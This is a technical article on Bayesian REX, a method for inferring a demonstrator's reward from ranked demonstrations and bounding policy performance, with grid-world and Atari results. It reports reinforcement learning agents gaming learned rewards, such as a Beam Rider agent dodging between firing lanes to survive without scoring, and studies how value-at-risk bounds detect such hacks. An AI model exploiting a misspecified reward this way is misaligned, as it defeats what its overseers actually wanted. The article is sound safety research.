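# Bayesian REX: Bayesian Reward Inference from Ranked Demonstrations

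## Inferring a demonstrator's reward before 2020

Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation) is an algorithm that infers a demonstrator's goal from ranked demonstrations. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It returns a probability distribution over possible goals, whereas most algorithms that scale to comparable tasks return a single best guess. The distribution is meant to help an agent that learns from demonstrations, and never sees the true measure of success, tell how well it is doing.

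The question matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from human demonstrations to help patients out of bed. Before it touches anyone, its operators would want an upper limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the limit is too high, the robot should get more demonstrations first.

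Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state from the current state and action. It also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, and usually a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives an agent's action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passes through. The return is the sum of the rewards along that trajectory, and the value of a policy is its expected return.

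In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent observes rewards and searches for a policy of high value, but in imitation learning it has only demonstrations. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, uses them as labelled examples to train a model that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. This takes little computation, but a small error can carry the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where the model has no examples and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL can generalise better but usually needs more computation, as well as access to the environment or a model of it.

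In IRL, behaviour underdetermines reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration perfectly because it makes every policy optimal, and less trivial ambiguities remain even when that reward is excluded. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a robot watching a person place a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already identified this degeneracy as a key issue, and more data of the same sort does not remove it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) determined exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of demonstrator behaviour, even when the learner knows the demonstrator's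 whole policy.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

One response is to pick a winner by some extra rule, for instance the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep all the candidates and give each a probability. That requires a model of how a demonstrator with reward function R would act. Theirs is now known as the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses action a in state s with probability

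P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q∗(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The optimal Q-value Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on. The parameter β expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. Suppose there are two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks between them at random, at β = 1 the better action has a probability of about 73%, and at β = 5 more than 99%.

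The model assumes that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so each observed choice is independent evidence about R. The likelihood of the full set of demonstrations D is then a product of these terms, one for each state and action in D. Bayes' theorem combines it with a prior P(R), which holds whatever the learner believes in advance:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward function minimises the expected loss over the posterior. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. They preferred the mean to the most probable reward function (the MAP reward) because posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks.

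No formula gives this posterior directly except in special cases. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a way to draw samples by a random walk that favours likelier hypotheses. For Bayesian IRL each step of the walk goes as follows:

1. From the current reward function R, propose a slightly different one, R′.
2. Solve the control problem for R′, that is, find its optimal policy and the optimal Q-values.
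3. Put those Q-values into the likelihood, multiply by the prior, and divide by the same product for R. The constant that would normalise the posterior cancels out.
4. Move to R′ with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at R. Record the position and repeat.

The second step takes the most computation, and it is unavoidable because the likelihood depends on Q-values. A Q-value depends on everything that can happen after an action, so changing the reward in one distant state can alter the Q-values in all the states that lead there. Small problems allow shortcuts. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps track of the current optimal policy as it moves along the chain, and when a new reward function makes that policy suboptimal, a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough to update it. They tested it on problems of 10 to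 1,000 states with known transition probabilities.

Atari games played from the screen come with no short list of states or table of transitions, so finding Q∗ for a proposed reward requires training a reinforcement learning agent on it. Brown and colleagues say a single posterior sample would take more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. Brown and Niekum ran chains of 10,000 steps on their small grid worlds. At 10 hours a step, a chain of that length would take over 11 years, and more machines would help little because each step starts from the one before.

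Researchers have since found a way to avoid this computation, though not before 2020. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues sampled Q-values and calculated the rewards from them, which takes far less computation than calculating Q-values from rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced MCMC with a fitted approximation to the posterior and applied their method to two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, from raw pixels. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) notes that samplers that plan for every proposal still need the heavy computation.

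### Bounding the loss of an unseen reward

What a posterior buys, where one can afford it, is a bound on performance. Brown and Niekum measured the shortfall of a policy π by its expected value difference,

EVD(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R).

The policy in question, called the evaluation policy, can come from any source, such as a programmer who wrote it by hand or an agent that learned it from the same demonstrations. Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies this loss by ten without changing which policies are optimal, so the scale has to be fixed. Brown and Niekum wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = wᵀφ(s), and fixed the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

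Brown and Niekum bounded the evaluation policy's loss using value at risk, a measure from finance. The 0.95 value at risk is the level that the loss exceeds with a posterior probability of only 5%. To estimate it, they drew reward functions from the posterior, computed the policy's loss under each, sorted the losses and took a high percentile, with a small margin for the finite number of samples. A more cautious bound would use the worst reward function that the linear form allows. That bound is easy to compute by putting all the weight on the feature where the demonstrator's and the evaluation policy's feature counts Φ (how much of each feature they accumulate) differ most. But it assumes that the demonstrator cares about only one feature, which the demonstrations may make very improbable.

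A simulated driving task shows the difference. A car moves down a three-lane highway faster than the surrounding traffic and can change lanes or leave the road. The reward depends on six features, five for the car's lateral position and one for collisions. Brown and Niekum supplied one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. They then bounded the loss of three policies, averaging the results over 20 repetitions. The "right-safe" policy avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane, "on-road" stays on the highway but ignores other cars, and "nasty" tries to hit them.

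| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 0.95 value-at-risk bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| on-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the careful driver as the most dangerous of the three policies, because its lane use differs most from the demonstration's and collisions are too rare to affect the feature counts much. The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly, because the demonstrator's individual choices make it unlikely that the reward function favors hitting cars.

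Brown and Niekum also compared their bound with an older theoretical guarantee on 200 random grid worlds. After one demonstration, the 0.95 value-at-risk bound averaged 0.94, and the older guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations to give a bound that low. The new bound was a true upper limit in 98% of trials.

These conditions were favourable, however, because the true reward in every grid world was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner knew about. The bound also depends on β. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the learner set β to 50, treating the demonstrations as nearly perfect, the bound often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but Brown and Niekum left open how to choose β for a given demonstrator. The drawback they stressed most was the amount of computation, since every sampled reward still required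 its own optimal policy.

### Learning from rankings

A second line of work from the same laboratory scaled to larger problems by no longer inferring a posterior over rewards. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. Standard IRL fits a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level of performance. T-REX instead fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. For example, if the better demonstrations of a game broke more bricks, a policy that breaks more bricks than any of them should score higher.

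T-REX takes demonstrations in order from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the sum of these rewards along a trajectory is its predicted return. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into a probability that the second trajectory is the better one:

P(τ₁ ≺ τ₂) = exp(return of τ₂) / (exp(return of τ₁) + exp(return of τ₂)).

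Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the ranking. This is ordinary binary classification, done without solving a control problem or interacting with the environment. A reinforcement learning agent then trains once, on the finished reward function. Any strict preference also rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts a tie between every pair.

For the Atari tests, the demonstrations were 12 playthroughs of each game by partly trained agents, ranked by true score, with the score hidden from the network. For most games, the network trained on 6,000 pairs of short clips from these playthroughs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. It scored 221 in Breakout, against 32 for the best demonstration, and 3,336 in Beam Rider, against 1,332. In Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. These scores are from the best of three training runs per game, so a typical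 run would have scored lower. Rankings from paid human raters agreed with the true order in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX trained on these rankings still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, a variant that needs no human ranking. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to a cloned policy and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. This assumes that more noise means worse performance, which *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns may fail in complex domains. Brown, Goo and Niekum also offered a reason why rankings are so informative. If the reward is linear in features, each preference rules out the weights on one side of a plane. If these cuts were random, each would halve the remaining possibilities, and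 seven would remove 99% of them. Real preferences are not random, so the figure is an idealisation.

But T-REX returns a single reward function, with no indication of how far to trust it. In the game Q∗bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, even though its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, a doubtful reward led to a score of zero, and only the hidden game score could distinguish that failure from the lucky success in Q∗bert.

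By the end of 2019, T-REX and other deep methods scaled but lacked the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian IRL, which did not scale. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, a workshop paper containing the first version of Bayesian REX, Brown and Niekum (2019) considered two ways to get both scale and uncertainty estimates. The first was to compute optimal Q-values much faster, but reinforcement learning on Atari took hours or days, and reusing what an agent had learned under one reward was not guaranteed to speed up training under the next. They chose the second, which was to find a likelihood that does not contain Q-values.

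## How Bayesian REX infers a distribution over rewards

The likelihood that Brown and Niekum chose in December 2019 was the Bradley-Terry model, which T-REX had already used to train a single reward function. Let the demonstrations be m trajectories τ₁, …, τ_m, and let C be a set of comparisons, in which the pair (i, j) means that τ_j is better than τ_i. The probability of these comparisons under a candidate reward function R is

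P(C | R) = ∏ exp(β R(τ_j)) / (exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j))),

where the product runs over all pairs in C, and R(τ) is a trajectory's predicted return. The parameter β again expresses confidence, though now in the comparisons rather than in the demonstrator's skill. C can be incomplete, so nobody has to compare every demonstration with every other.

As in T-REX, evaluating a new R requires no optimal policy and no rollouts (fresh runs of a policy in the environment). The algorithm only adds up the rewards along each recorded trajectory and compares the totals. The learner loses some information this way, because rankings only let it compare recorded trajectories, while optimal Q-values would let it compare the demonstrator's action with every alternative, including those nobody tried.

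The workshop version took its 65 features from networks that T-REX had trained on the rankings. In some games the resulting posterior ranked policies poorly, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings. The July 2020 ICML version keeps the same likelihood and mainly changes how the features are learned.

### A linear reward on frozen features

Without a control problem to solve, most of the computation is in the neural network. If MCMC proposals could change any weight in the network, each proposal would require passing every state of every demonstration through the whole network again. For N proposals and m demonstrations of T steps each, this would take O(mTN|R|) operations, where |R| is the number of operations in one pass through the network.

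Bayesian REX therefore freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn a state s into a feature embedding φ(s), a vector of k numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them, so R(s) = w·φ(s). The weights w are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum over a trajectory:

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ(τ).

The feature counts Φ(τ) do not depend on w, so the algorithm computes them once for each demonstration and stores them. Each proposal then requires only m dot products of length k, and the total computation falls to O(mT|R| + mkN). For example, with 12 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, 64 features and 100,000 proposals, freezing the layers reduces the number of network runs from 1.2 billion to 12,000. The proposals add about 77 million multiplications, which is little work for a laptop. The expected return of any policy is likewise the dot product of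 w and the policy's expected feature counts, and the performance bounds rely on this.

The result is a last-layer posterior, which covers uncertainty about the weights w but not about the features φ. If the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, no choice of w can represent it, and the posterior will not widen to reflect the omission. Brown and colleagues left detecting missing features to future work.

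### Training the features

The features, too, have to come from the demonstrations. For Atari, the network receives four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and compresses them into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on five tasks at once, adding up the five losses with weights that they tuned by hand:

- Inverse dynamics: predict the action from the embeddings of two consecutive states. The features must encode the movement of whatever the player controls, though they can ignore almost everything else.
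- Forward dynamics: predict the next embedding from the current one and the action, five steps in a row. This requires information about short-term changes in the environment.
- Temporal distance: given two states from the same demonstration, predict how many steps lie between them. The features must track long-term progress.
- Variational autoencoder: reconstruct the original frames from the embedding. This pushes the features to retain something about every part of the screen, and it acts as a regulariser on the other tasks.
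- T-REX loss: given clips from two demonstrations, predict which demonstration ranks higher. This is the only task that uses the rankings.

The autoencoder has a deep decoder, but the other four tasks each have only one layer on top of the embedding. This encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use, which matters because the reward function is later a weighted sum of the embedding. Training used 60,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 steps long, from the same 12 demonstrations that MCMC uses later. Enduro, a racing game, instead used 10,000 pairs of whole trajectories. The two dynamics tasks also require a record of the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX did not need.

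Plots of the features over time suggest that some are relevant to the score. In Enduro, certain features rise when the player passes a car and others fall when a car passes the player, and the true reward counts both events. In Breakout, a broken brick often causes a small spike, but many features mostly measure how much time has passed. In Space Invaders, the decoder reproduces the enemy ships but seems to leave out the player's ship, though Brown and colleagues thought the embedding probably still contained its position.

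### Sampling the weights

MCMC then samples values of w. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and w, so doubling w has the same effect as doubling β, the confidence in the rankings. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 and fixed the length of w at 1, so that its squared entries add up to 1. (In the workshop version, the absolute values add up to 1 instead.) The chain starts at a random w of length 1. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new w by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the current one and rescaling the result to length 1. It then accepts or rejects the proposal as in Bayesian IRL, but uses the ranking likelihood instead of the one based on Q-values.

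The default σ was 0.005, so each proposal turns the 64-dimensional weight vector by a little over two degrees. For Seaquest, a submarine game, σ was ten times larger. Each chain ran for 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 as burn-in, because those steps still depend on the starting point. They kept every 20th sample of the rest to reduce the correlation between neighbours, which left 9,750 samples.

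Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 comparisons, the number of distinct pairs among 12 demonstrations. That time excludes pre-training the features and training a policy afterwards. Both ran on a graphics processor, but each happens once rather than for every sample.

A fast chain is useful only if it covers the whole posterior. There is little direct evidence that Bayesian REX's chain does. The workshop paper plotted three randomly chosen weights for Breakout, which appeared to mix rapidly. Brown and colleagues listed rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their bounds, along with good features and accurate preferences.

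### Weak points in the inference

Bayesian REX uses the rankings twice, whereas a strict Bayesian calculation counts each piece of evidence once. The T-REX loss first shapes the features so that a weighted sum of them reproduces the rankings. MCMC then scores each w by how well it reproduces the same rankings, as if the features had been learned from other data. If the features learned in pre-training reflect an accidental pattern in the 12 playthroughs, weights that rely on it will look well supported, and the posterior can be too narrow. The other four pre-training tasks make this less likely, but they use the same playthroughs. Brown and colleagues warned that features trained on rankings alone may overfit, but they did not measure how much using the rankings twice narrows the posterior.

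The formula for the prior contains a misprint. According to the paper's text, the prior requires the worst demonstration, τ₁, to have a non-negative predicted return, so that the sampled rewards will work well in reinforcement learning. But the printed formula allows w only if exp(β w·Φ(τ₁)) < 0, which rules out every reward function because an exponential is never negative. The condition that matches the text is w·Φ(τ₁) ≥ 0. Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the error.

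Brown and colleagues' further argument that this prior is harmless is only partly right. They claimed that affine changes to the rewards (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) do not affect the likelihood. Adding a constant to every trajectory's return has no effect, because the likelihood depends on differences between returns, but rescaling does. At β = 1, if two returns differ by 1, the better trajectory has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, the scale of the reward can be inferred from unlimited noisy comparisons of this type, because the frequency of errors depends on how far apart two returns are. With error-free comparisons, only the order of the returns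 can be inferred, not the scale of the reward.

Adding a constant to the reward of every state adds more to the return of a longer trajectory, so the change cancels only between trajectories of equal length. The sampler also cannot freely raise all returns, because w has a fixed norm and the features are frozen. The prior excludes the half of the sphere of weight vectors on which the worst demonstration has a negative return. This is a real assumption about the reward, although it leaves the odds between the remaining weight vectors unchanged.

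### Comparison with Bayesian IRL in grid worlds

Bayesian IRL is computationally feasible on small problems, so it can be compared directly with Bayesian REX there. Brown and colleagues built 100 random grid worlds of 6 by 6 cells, with four binary features and a true reward that was a weighted sum of those features. Both algorithms had access to the features. Each demonstration lasted at most 20 steps, and β was 50 for both methods. The researchers measured the loss of a policy that optimises the posterior's mean reward.

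| Demonstrations | Algorithm | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for Bayesian IRL, ranked suboptimal for Bayesian REX | Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| | Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Ranked suboptimal for both | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
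| Optimal for both | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

When each method received the kind of data it was designed for, Bayesian REX did far worse with two or five demonstrations and about equally well with ten or more. The number of comparisons explains much of this, since two demonstrations give one comparison, ten give 45 and thirty give 435. The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks ranked by true return, and thirty of them were as informative as thirty optimal demonstrations.

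Bayesian IRL failed when it too received suboptimal demonstrations, and more data did not help. This is a harsh test, because setting β to 50 makes it treat poor moves as nearly perfect. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried a variant of Bayesian IRL that learns from both good and bad examples, labelling the top of 20 ranked demonstrations as good and the bottom as bad. Its best loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

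Bayesian REX performed worse than Bayesian IRL when given only optimal demonstrations. These provided no rankings, so Brown and colleagues generated random walks and ranked each one below the demonstrations. With 30 demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.034, more than five times that of Bayesian IRL, and it had stopped improving at 20. Comparisons between optimal and random behaviour identify the broad direction of the reward, but settling the finer trade-offs would require examples of slightly suboptimal behaviour. Brown and colleagues concluded that Bayesian IRL is the natural choice when someone has a few near-optimal demonstrations and can solve the control problem quickly.

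These experiments used error-free rankings and the correct features, so the results support the likelihood but not the feature learning.

### Learning to play Atari games

The Atari experiments tested the whole method on five games. Brown and colleagues used the same 12 suboptimal demonstrations per game as T-REX, again with correct rankings and the score hidden. They took the mean and MAP rewards from the posterior and trained a separate agent on each for 50 million frames, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also compared the results with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent to match the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions. GAIL cannot use rankings, so they gave it ten demonstrations comparable to the best one. The scores are averages over 30 playthroughs.

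| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Two tables in the paper's appendix give the same Bayesian REX scores with the mean and MAP labels swapped. The labels above are very probably correct, because separate evaluations of the trained policies match them. In Enduro, for instance, the mean-reward policy averaged 497 in a second set of playthroughs, and the MAP policy averaged 134.

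Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games, although the MAP policy's margin in Seaquest was only 6 points. The mean-reward policy also beat T-REX in three games. Its lead in Space Invaders is within the noise, as individual scores had a standard deviation of 483. Its leads in Beam Rider and Breakout are large, even though the T-REX scores are the best of three training runs.

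It is less clear that the Bayesian inference produced these gains. T-REX squashed its rewards into a fixed range before passing them to PPO, while Bayesian REX passed them on unchanged, which Brown and colleagues found worked better. The workshop version used T-REX's own features and already scored 393 and 420 in Breakout with the mean and MAP rewards, so the new features were not responsible for the improvement there. In Beam Rider it scored only 879 and 1,843, well below T-REX, so the later pre-training seems to have made the difference in that game.

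The results also don't settle whether to optimise the mean or the MAP reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that optimising the mean minimises expected loss under the posterior, but the true reward may lie far from the posterior's centre. In the 2020 version, the mean did better in three of the five games, most clearly in Enduro. In the earlier workshop version, the MAP reward did better in four of the five, including Enduro.

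Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the T-REX loss, and again with only the four self-supervised tasks, to find out which pre-training tasks mattered. The table below gives the higher of the mean and MAP scores because the labels in this comparison are unreliable.

| Game | T-REX loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
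| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The combination beat the T-REX loss alone in three games, though only negligibly in Enduro, and did clearly worse in Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues did not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The evidence against using the self-supervised tasks alone is much clearer, since the resulting policies scored below the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders. Training features without the rankings would have avoided using the same evidence twice, but in these three games those features did not capture enough of what earns points.

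## Performance bounds and the detection of reward hacking

Brown and colleagues could tell good Atari policies from bad ones because they had the game scores. An agent that learns from ranked demonstrations has no such scores, so it must judge a policy by the posterior alone. They formalised this task as high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. It starts from a Markov decision process without its reward function, an evaluation policy π, a set of demonstrations D, a tolerated failure rate δ, and a performance statistic g(π, R), which measures how well π does under a reward function R. The aim is a lower bound ĝ(π, D) that satisfies

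Pr(g(π, R∗) ≥ ĝ(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R∗ is the demonstrator's true reward function. At δ = 0.05, the bound may exceed the policy's true performance at most 5% of the time.

In the Atari experiments, the statistic is the policy's expected return. Unlike Brown and Niekum's earlier bounds on loss, a bound on return does not require optimal policies, but it does not show how much better another policy could do.

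Bayesian REX computes the bound in three steps:

1. Run the policy 100 times, sum the feature embeddings along each run, and average the sums. The result estimates the policy's expected feature counts Φ.
2. Stack the sampled weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and compute WΦ. Each entry is the policy's expected return under one sampled reward function.
3. Sort the entries and take the 5th percentile, the 0.05-VaR.

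With 9,750 samples and 64 features, the second step takes 624,000 multiplications, and the third picks the 488th lowest entry. The percentile reflects variation across reward functions but not across runs, because the first step has already averaged over runs. So a policy that usually does well but occasionally fails badly can still have a high bound.

### A worked example

An invented game with two features, hits and time alive, shows how the bound can expose a policy that exploits the learned reward. Three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, have feature counts of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). Four candidate weight vectors have equal prior probability, and β is 1. An honest policy has feature counts of (5, 4), while an idle policy that survives for a long time without hitting anything has (0, 50).

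| Candidate weights (hits, time alive) | Posterior probability | Return of honest policy | Return of idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.35 | 6.4 | 30 |
| (1, 0) | 0.27 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 4 | 50 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.10 | 1.6 | −30 |
| **Posterior mean** | | 4.9 | 21 |
| **0.05-VaR** | | 1.6 | −30 |

Hits and survival rise together in the demonstrations, so the rankings don't show which one matters. On average, the idle policy scores more than four times as high as the honest one. But the last candidate reward function, which penalises survival, still has a 10% probability, enough to lower the idle policy's performance bound to −30.

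Suppose the features or the sampler had left only the first and third candidates. Both explain the rankings well, so the data would not reveal that anything is missing. The idle policy's bound would be 30 and the honest policy's would be 4, so comparing the bounds would not detect the hack. The bound can detect a hack only if the posterior gives enough weight to a reward function that assigns the hack a low return.

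### Checkpoints and idle policies in Atari

Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true score of each game and saved four checkpoints, A to D, of increasing quality. They also added a No-Op policy. It never releases the ball in Breakout, and in Beam Rider and Seaquest it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The table gives each policy's 0.05-VaR, with its true average score in brackets.

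| Game | A | B | C | D | No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 (481) | 11.9 (703) | 24.9 (1,829) | 31.5 (2,587) | −1,557.1 (0) |
| Breakout | 0.5 (1.9) | 3.7 (15.8) | 5.8 (27.7) | 6.2 (41.2) | 1.0 (0) |
| Enduro | 48.2 (7.3) | 52.0 (26.0) | 135.8 (145.0) | 192.9 (199.8) | −31.7 (0) |
| Seaquest | 10.8 (339) | 24.1 (827) | 25.4 (872) | 25.3 (888) | 842.5 (0) |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 (195) | 48.7 (436) | 63.6 (575) | 63.8 (598) | 3.8 (0) |

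The bounds rank the checkpoints correctly in four games and narrowly misorder C and D in Seaquest, where the two are almost equally good. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because better checkpoints also tend to survive longer. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, ranking A to D by run length alone would have given the correct order. Brown and colleagues noticed this correlation and added the No-Op policy to test whether the learned reward simply favoured long runs.

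No-Op's bound is below those of all four checkpoints in three games, but only in Beam Rider is the bound needed to rank it last. In Enduro and Space Invaders, No-Op survives no longer than the checkpoints and already has the lowest mean return under the posterior. In Beam Rider, its mean return is 102.5, compared with 57.6 for checkpoint D. No-Op earns only about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for D, but its runs are 34 times as long. This length also magnifies small differences in the reward that posterior samples assign to idling, and enough samples make that reward negative to give a bound of −1,557.1.

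In Seaquest, the posterior contained too little of that disagreement. At least 95% of the sampled reward functions gave the No-Op policy a return of 842.5 or more, so its bound was over 30 times higher than any checkpoint's, even though it never scores a point.

The method partly failed on Breakout, where No-Op's bound is above A's. No-Op ran for only 7,000 steps in this test. If its feature counts grow in proportion to time, which is plausible when the ball never moves, a full run of 99,994 steps would have a bound of about 14, more than twice D's.

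The bound also erred in the other direction in Breakout. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, almost ten times as much as D, but its bound was −370.2, far below No-Op's. Brown and colleagues suggested that this happened because the demonstrations never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out a reward function that penalises hitting those rows. Caution about unfamiliar behaviour is reasonable, but selecting policies by this bound would have meant rejecting the best one and keeping one that does nothing. The bounds handled unfamiliar policies better in Enduro and Space Invaders, where they correctly ordered all seven policies, including the ones trained on the mean and MAP rewards. The mean-reward policies in those games scored about twice as much as D.

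These results are sensitive to the features. In the workshop version, which used T-REX's features, Brown and Niekum ran No-Op in Breakout for the full 99,994 steps and got a bound of −134.9, below A's −1.7. The same posterior correctly ranked both trained policies above D. In Enduro, however, the workshop version incorrectly ranked A above B and C above D. The 2020 version corrected the Enduro rankings but did worse in Breakout, with the same 12 demonstrations per game.

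### Repairs with extra rankings

Both failures were easy to fix once noticed. For Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added a 3,000-step segment of No-Op to the ranked demonstrations and reran MCMC. No-Op's bound dropped from 842.5 to −578.2, although D's bound then fell slightly below B's. For Breakout, they added one run of No-Op and one of the MAP policy. No-Op's bound fell to −13.5, the MAP policy's rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the bounds then put all six policies in the right order.

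Because the features stayed frozen, repairing the posterior takes minutes. Brown and colleagues saw this as a natural way to keep a human involved. The learner proposes policies, a person ranks a run or two, and the posterior changes. But the person has to find the bad policy first. The added runs also came from the policies being tested, so the improved bounds do not show that the posterior would catch a different hack.

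An extra ranking also cannot supply a reward function that the features cannot express. In the invented game, ranking the idle run last eliminates the two candidates that reward survival, and the idle policy's mean return falls from 21 to about −9.5. If only the first and third candidates are available, both contradict the new ranking. The first contradicts it less, so it gets almost all the probability, and the idle policy still has a bound of 30, compared with 6.4 for the honest policy.

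### A learned hack and deliberate misbehaviour

A person designed the No-Op hack, but reinforcement learning had also produced a hack by itself. An agent trained on an earlier version of Bayesian REX that did not use all the pre-training tasks learned to tap left and right repeatedly in Beam Rider. This kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it survived for a very long time but scored almost nothing. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with those of two others.

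| Policy | Posterior mean | 0.05-VaR | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Left-right hack | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

The hack correctly ranks last, but cutting all runs to the same length removed its main advantage. Its bound is positive, so the bound would probably have kept growing over a longer run. The other two policies are in the wrong order. The one trained on the learned reward has nearly twice the bound of the other, which scores more than three times as many points. Training searched for behaviour that the learned reward rates highly, which favours behaviour it overrates. In this case the rest of the posterior shared the error, so the lower bound did not correct it.

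One of the researchers also played three games in deliberately odd ways. In Beam Rider, the researcher recorded four demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, including one that involved moving and firing constantly while trying not to hit anything. The bounds ranked all four correctly. In Enduro, the bounds correctly ranked good driving above alternately passing cars and falling back, and ramming other cars had the lowest bound. The Space Invaders demonstrations were harder to rank because they differed in length.

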